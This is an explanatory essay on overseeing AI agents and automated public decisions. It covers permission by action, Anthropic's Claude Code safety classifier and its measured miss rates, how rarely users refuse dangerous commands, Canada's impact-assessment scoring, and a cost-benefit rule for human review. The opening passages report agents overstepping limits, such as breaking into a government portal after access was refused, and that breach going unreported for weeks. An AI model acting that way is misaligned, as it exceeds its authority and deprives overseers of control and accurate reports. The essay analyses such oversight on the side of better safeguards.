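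One incident can't show how often agents behave this way, and OpenAI's agents may have looked up many statistics without trouble. But any estimate of how often they misbehave depends on how reliably incidents are detected and reported. For twelve weeks, a government official who asked whether such agents had ever broken into an Australian government site would have been wrongly told that they hadn't.

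The Australian government has since accepted all the recommendations of a review of the case. According to The Standard, it plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting is currently voluntary.

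### Permission for each action

One reply to this is to attach permission to a system's actions instead of labelling the system. The office manager's agent could then sort invoices without asking, but would need her approval to pay them. The Knight essay's approver setting works roughly like this.

Permission would depend on how reversible the action is and on its reach, meaning how many people it affects and whether it goes beyond the user's own files and accounts. For an office agent, the rule might work as follows.

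| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | The user can change it back at once | Her own folder | Act alone |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Nobody can restore it | Her own folder | Ask |
| Draft an email to customers | The user can edit or delete it | Nobody else yet | Act alone |
| Send the email to 5,000 customers | Nobody can unsend it | 5,000 people | Ask |
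| Pay a £40 invoice from a regular supplier | The supplier can refund it | Two businesses | Act alone, up to a daily limit |
| Pay £40,000 into a new account | The money may be gone | The whole business | Ask |

In August 2026, Anthropic made a version of this the default in Claude Code for several of its plans. By default, the agent used to ask the user before each action. Now a classifier program checks each action first. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval each time.

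The name of an action often isn't enough to classify it. Sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending the same code to a public one could leak it, so the classifier checks the destination. It also checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

Judging actions as they happen therefore deals fairly well with a change of setting, since the check can use the current facts. It is worse at catching harmful combinations. An agent that may pay up to £50 without asking can pay out £5,000 in a hundred payments, unless the total is also capped. The woman's insurance would still have lapsed, because cancelling an unused card and archiving some messages would each have looked harmless. A check on single actions can't detect that three taxi companies refuse the same customers, or that officials are out of practice. To find these problems, someone has to look at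 many actions together, for example by auditing a sample.

The Medicare case calls for a further rule that an agent should stop when another organisation's system refuses it access. Its user's approval shouldn't be enough to let it continue, because the user has no authority to grant that access. A check for only deletions and payments might have let the agent continue, since reading a file changes nothing on a portal. But the portal belonged to someone else, and nobody can take back information once it has got out.

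The classifier can also be wrong. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

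### How many actions are irreversible?

If most of an agent's actions were irreversible, requiring permission for each irreversible action would bring back the constant requests that people wanted to avoid. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents built on its models in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would have to ask about four of them. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

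This is encouraging for permission by action, but many tasks could still include an irreversible action. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of 100 actions included at least one would be 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true share of tasks may be lower. The study can't measure that share because it looked at each call separately and couldn't reconstruct the longer sequences the calls belonged to.

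The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many steps. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. If an agent made 99 edits and then sent a customer a damaging email, only one of its 100 actions would count as irreversible.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. Those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the figure of 73% is probably too high. More generally, a model that fails to identify an action as irreversible when it acts may make the same mistake when it grades the action.

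The errors could also make agents look more dangerous than they were. Claude couldn't verify whether a financial trade had really gone through, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

Reversibility is also only part of impact. Claude separately scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Most scores were low, but calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and calls that moved reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8. Anthropic left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, so a dangerous use that only a few customers had tried wouldn't appear. All the data came from one provider, and agents built on other companies' models may do different work.

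### Do people read the requests?

Asking permission for each action also requires someone to consider the requests properly. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

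Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and concludes that governments shouldn't require approval of each action. The interruptions are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much (17%). Neither is the same as stopping something harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

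Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of the calls for highly complex tasks. This isn't surprising, since complex tasks have more steps to approve, but it means people supervise the agent least when they would find it hardest to predict what it will do.

Later figures from Anthropic make approval look even less reliable. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so even a careful user would have approved nearly all of them. To test how users respond to a harmful request, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused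 it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence for the habit of saying yes than the hospital studies of drug warnings, though tiredness could explain some of the drop. The testers also had less to lose than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects.

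The comparison with the classifier leaves out false alarms. A program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, but it would have been useless because it would also have blocked the harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but it doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

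Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users had chosen between manual approval and the classifier themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model again graded the sessions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use the classifier finish more work.

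Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Many of them may have preferred a different approach, so this doesn't prove that they were catching dangers. But a plan lets people see the steps together. The woman working abroad might have approved cancelling the card and archiving the messages if asked about each separately, but remembered her insurance if she had seen both on the same list.

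## How should impact and autonomy be weighed against each other?

Whether a person approves single actions or whole plans, somebody has to decide how serious an action must be before it needs approval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to use a questionnaire to score any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a member of the public. The score determines whether software may make the final decision.

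According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, so departments can't avoid it by adding a human step. A spam filter in a government office would ordinarily fall outside the directive, since moving mail to a junk folder isn't an administrative decision about anyone.

### Canada's questionnaire

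The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them, worth up to 52 points, cover the decision's possible effects on the environment and on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, including how long the effects would last and whether they would be reversible. Questions about data are worth slightly more, up to 55 points. The rest cover the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The department's score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level.

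| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, perpetual and irreversible | Only a person |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the next amendment, kept the same division. The government amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the improvements. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying American risk guidance in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems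 to comply.

Other duties increase with the level. Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains. Under the 2023 text, a Level IV system needs at least two outside reviewers and approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done about the risks, such as consulting people, checking its data and setting up a way to appeal. A department can take 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 80% of these points, but gets no reduction if it earns less.

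This can change who makes the decision. Suppose the welfare program scores 95 points for risk, or 56% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where an official must make each final decision. If the office earns 62 points for its precautions, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the program moves to Level II, where it may stop payments by itself. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III.

Some credit for precautions is reasonable, because a quick appeal makes a mistake easier to reverse and so lowers the system's impact. But departments also earn points for keeping audit trails and completing a privacy assessment, and neither would restore a lost tenancy. The credit lets a department replace an official's judgement of each file with good general procedures, even if they would do little for the person whose payments stop.

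### What the score can miss

Because the score is a sum, a low risk in one area can offset a high risk in another. A system with the highest possible marks for both its impact and its type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. It would probably get some of them, since such serious decisions usually involve personal data. But a program like Robodebt, which applied one fixed, easily explained rule, would presumably get few points for its algorithm, even though that rule was the problem.

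The instructions for missing information are odder, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option, which makes the system look safer. The government reduces the problem by requiring a second assessment just before the system goes into use, when the department should know more, and regular reviews afterwards. Still, a department that doesn't know whether anyone could reverse a decision would do better to assume that nobody could.

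*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, notes that the Canadian tool, unlike the others in the study, scores answers in real time. This helps an honest official see which design choices add risk, but it would also help an official who wanted to keep the score at 50%.

The choice of points can also be criticized. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) discusses a model with the same two scores, one for raw impact and one for mitigation. It criticizes the model for using different scoring ranges for different variables without a transparent reason, and for scores that appear contradictory. It is better that Canada publishes its points than hides them, but publishing them doesn't explain why data should count for slightly more than impact.

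Other critics focus on what happens once a system is running. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites errors in immigration as a sign that public services can fail without human judgement. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. These demands would be excessive for a system that answers routine enquiries, but they are fair for one that can stop someone's income.

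Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the people involved contribute. In November 2025, Canada published a register of AI systems in the federal government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. They argue that the register obscures the discretion and training that people need to operate the systems, and offers "visibility without contestability". They didn't audit the systems, so their findings don't show whether the directive leads to better decisions. A department could investigate that by comparing how often tribunals overturn similar decisions at Level II and Level III.

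### Which parts of a decision should be automatic?

Canada's directive gives a whole system one level. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed choosing a separate level of automation for each part of a job: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Under their model, the designer first considers how a level of automation would affect the people who work with it, who might lose track of what is happening, become complacent or get out of practice. She then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful its mistakes would be. In air traffic control, the researchers would automate much of the gathering and analysis of information, but would leave the choice of action largely to software only where the risk was low.

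In the welfare office, this might mean letting the software collect and compare records by itself and recommend what to do, while an official decides whether to stop a payment. This arrangement is sensible, but the automated steps can still do harm, since a misfiled letter can decide a case.

The model also leaves a lot to the designer's judgement. It gives her factors to consider but doesn't specify how reliable the software must be before a €5,000 mistake becomes acceptable.

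A Responsibility Index from 2025 extends Moor's four kinds of ethical agent with three factors: how complex a system is, how much autonomy it has and how predictably it behaves. Each factor corresponds to duties in the EU's AI Act: risk management for complex systems, human oversight for autonomous ones, and records that let people trace and interpret what happened for unpredictable ones. Under the index, systems that are complex, autonomous and hard to predict would face the strictest oversight. Its thresholds for autonomy and unpredictability still need to be adjusted empirically.

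The index may help to show where a responsibility gap is likely, which is its purpose, but it is a poor guide to how much freedom a system should have because it leaves out the seriousness of the possible harm. A spam filter that keeps learning from its user may be complex, autonomous and hard to predict, while Robodebt's averaging, which did far more harm, was simple and completely predictable. The index also measures autonomy, whereas an office deciding whether to supervise a program still has to choose how much autonomy to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a choice when it grades agents by the user's role.

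### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose software proposes an action that a person could check before it happens. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *d* the chance that the person catches a wrong action. Checking then reduces the average loss by *p* × *d* × *L*.

Checking also takes time, which costs *c*, and reviewers sometimes block good actions by mistake. If they block a good action with probability *f*, and a good action brings a benefit of *B*, these mistakes cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* on average. A review is therefore worthwhile if

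*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

This assumes that an error does no harm if the reviewer catches it and that a good action is permanently lost if she blocks it, but neither is quite true. An official who wrongly blocks a suspension, for instance, can usually order it the next month.

In one invented case, software sorts employees' expense claims into categories such as travel and meals. In another, software suspends a benefit. In both cases, the software is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors.

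| | Sorting an expense claim | Suspending a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance that review catches it (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | €5 | €5,000 |
| Cost of a review (*c*) | €0.50 | €20 |
| Chance of blocking a good action (*f*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Benefit of a good action (*B*) | €1 | €100 |
| **Average saving from review** | **€0.05** | **€50** |
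| **Average cost of review** | **€0.51** | **€24.90** |

Reviewing each expense claim costs about ten times as much as it saves. Better reviewers wouldn't help, since even one who caught every error would save only €0.10 per claim. If the reviewer's time costs €30 an hour, she would have to check each claim in under five seconds for the review to be worthwhile.

Reviewing each suspension saves about twice what it costs, even though a review takes 40 minutes at the same hourly rate and the official misses half the errors. Review would still save more than it costs if either the loss were only €2,500 or the error rate were just over 1%.

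It would also hold if the official caught only 26% of the errors, but experiments on human review show that people can do worse. In Anthropic's test, for example, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If the official caught only that share of wrong suspensions, each review would save €13.60 and cost €24.90.

The program should not necessarily act alone then, because the rule only compares the program with and without review, and both options may be bad. Without review, correct suspensions bring an average benefit of €98 and wrong ones an average loss of €100, so the program does slightly more harm than good. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, the office gains €23.10 for each proposed suspension, but with one who catches 13.6%, it loses €13.30. With the weaker reviewer, both options do net harm, so the office should improve the program or the review before it suspends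 anyone, which is close to what Green recommends.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say that policymakers who worry about an algorithm usually make the mistake of adding a person and assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a formality. In the rule, a formality has a *d* of zero, so no loss is large enough to justify it.

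A review can cost more than the reviewer's wages. Suppose the habit of approving trivial requests lowers an official's chance of catching a wrong suspension from 50% to 40%. Each of her suspension reviews then saves €10 less, and that loss wouldn't appear in the budget for checking expense claims.

### Checking a sample

If the company stops approving each expense claim, it can still check some afterwards. Suppose a fault affects 2% of claims, and a reviewer checks 200 random claims. If she recognises the fault half the time, she has a 1% chance of finding it in any given claim. Her chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%.

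Checking the sample costs €100, at €0.50 per claim. If the company handles 10,000 claims a month, the fault costs it €1,000 a month until somebody fixes it. Checking every claim would cost about €5,000 a month and prevent half of that loss. The sample is much cheaper because software errors repeat. A reviewer who finds one wrongly sorted train ticket may trace it to a mistaken rule, and correcting that rule prevents the same error in every later claim.

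Audits can therefore replace approval of each action, at least where errors do little harm and the company can correct them later. Canada's 2024 draft similarly lets systems at Levels I and II decide without direct human involvement, but people take part in quality assurance and can override decisions. It would also have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find problems. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, recommends logging reviewers' decisions and testing the review process on a sample. Testing is the most direct way for an organisation to measure its own *d*. For example, it could plant known errors among the files and count how many the reviewers catch.

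A sample of 200 claims is much less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affected one claim in 1,000, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including an affected claim. A rare fault may not matter much when an error costs €5, but it would matter if each error made somebody lose her home.

The 87% figure also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every instance of the fault. In practice, she may always notice a misread number but not know the rule for foreign travel. The sample would then have a 98% chance of revealing a number fault that affects 2% of claims, but no chance of revealing a fault with foreign travel, however many claims she checks. The company should probably use more than one reviewer, each with different knowledge.

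Timing is a bigger problem for benefits. If the program made 10,000 suspensions before anyone looked at a sample, about 200 people would already have lost their payments wrongly. The office could instead have the program list the suspensions it would make, and check a sample before letting it stop any payments. Such a trial would very probably have exposed Robodebt's averaging, provided the reviewers could ask for payslips. It would supplement the review of each suspension, since the remaining errors would still be serious.

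### How ethical sensitivity changes the calculation

An error rate of 2% is an average, and the errors may be concentrated in unusual cases. Suppose the program proposes 1,000 suspensions. Of these, 950 are ordinary, and the program gets 5 wrong. The other 50 involve something unusual, such as a hospital stay, and it gets 15 wrong.

Reviewing an ordinary case now saves about €13 and costs about €25, so it isn't worthwhile. Reviewing an unusual case saves €750 and costs €23.50. If the office could review just the 50 unusual cases, it would gain about €36,000 after costs, compared with about €25,000 from reviewing all 1,000.

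To avoid having an official read every file, the office needs a program with enough ethical sensitivity to pick out the unusual cases and pass them on. Otherwise, the office knows only that each file has a 2% chance of being wrong and can't tell which ones to check.

On these figures, the program would have to find at least 35 of the 50 unusual cases before it could handle the rest without review. If it found only 25, the files it kept would contain 12 or 13 errors, an error rate of about 1.3%. Reviewing those files would still be worthwhile, so the office would have to go back to checking everything. The threshold of 35 assumes that the cases the program misses are no worse than the ones it finds, which may be optimistic.

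A program that could also resolve the unusual cases correctly would have a lower *p*. If it got only 1 of the 50 wrong, there would be 6 errors in 1,000, and reviewing every suspension would no longer be worthwhile. So the rule gives a sensitive system more autonomy, but only to the extent that its sensitivity prevents errors.

Sensitivity matters most when the cases change. The office can measure *p* only on files it already has. If it tested the program on claimants with steady jobs and then used it on fruit pickers who work four months a year, the 2% it measured would be nearly worthless. An official who saw the first few fruit pickers' files might notice that they were different. An insensitive program would process them without signalling a problem, and its error rate could be far above 2% by the next audit.

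None of the risk areas in Canada's questionnaire is specifically about a system's ability to recognise an exception. A department says whether its system learns and whether it can explain its outputs, but a system could do both and still lack this ability.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a person's rights as something the office can trade for money. If officials' salaries rose until each review cost €60, the total cost of reviewing a suspension would be €64.90, more than the €50 it saves, so under the rule the office should stop reviewing. But a claimant who is entitled to have a person consider her case doesn't lose that entitlement because officials have become more expensive. Article 22 of the GDPR, for instance, contains no exception for rising costs. An office should first find out what it owes people, and use the calculation only for reviews it isn't obliged to do. The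 view that machines should never decide to kill likewise doesn't depend on the size of *p* or *L*.

The rule also handles irreversible losses badly. An average loss of €5,000 could mean that everyone loses about €5,000, or that 99 people out of 100 lose €3,000 and the other loses her home and €203,000. The rule gives the same answer for both, but people can reasonably care more about preventing the second because nobody can put it right later. When an action can't be undone, waiting also has value because the office may learn more. The rule ignores this because it compares acting now with not acting at all. Before a suspension, an office could warn the claimant and continue paying until she has had time to reply.

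The distribution of errors also matters. Twenty wrong suspensions among 1,000 claimants give the same error rate whether they fall at random or all fall on people whose foreign names the software matches badly. The second case is discrimination, and losing a month's income may do more damage to people who already have less. An office could give extra weight to losses that fall on poorer people, but it would still have to check errors group by group, because an average would hide the pattern.

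Often nobody knows the probabilities either. Suppose the office checks 200 suspensions and finds no errors. That is too little evidence to justify ending the reviews. If officials catch only half the errors in the files they check, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and reviewing is worthwhile at anything above about 1%. The office would need about 600 clean files in a row to rule out a rate above 1%, and the result would apply only to the kinds of claimant in the sample. It makes sense to assume that a new system has a high error rate until there is evidence of a lower one. Canada's instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score does the reverse.

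The least technical difficulty is deciding who sets *L*. The welfare office pays for the reviews, while most of the loss from a wrong suspension falls on the claimant. If the office counted only its own costs, such as €200 to correct the file and send the missing payments, a review would appear to save only €2 and the program would run unattended. That result would be wrong even if the office reported every number honestly. The same conflict of interest exists in Canada, where the department that wants a system also fills in the questionnaire.

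Claimants could help set the figure, since they know what happens when a payment doesn't arrive. An official might not think to include a bounced rent payment or a loan at a ruinous interest rate. Past compensation awards would give a starting point, though they cover only people who complained and won. The office should publish its figures for *L* and *d*, with the evidence for them, so that a tribunal or a journalist can challenge them. People outside the office should be able to see, for example, whether the decision to leave the program unsupervised depends on valuing a lost tenancy at less than €2,500.
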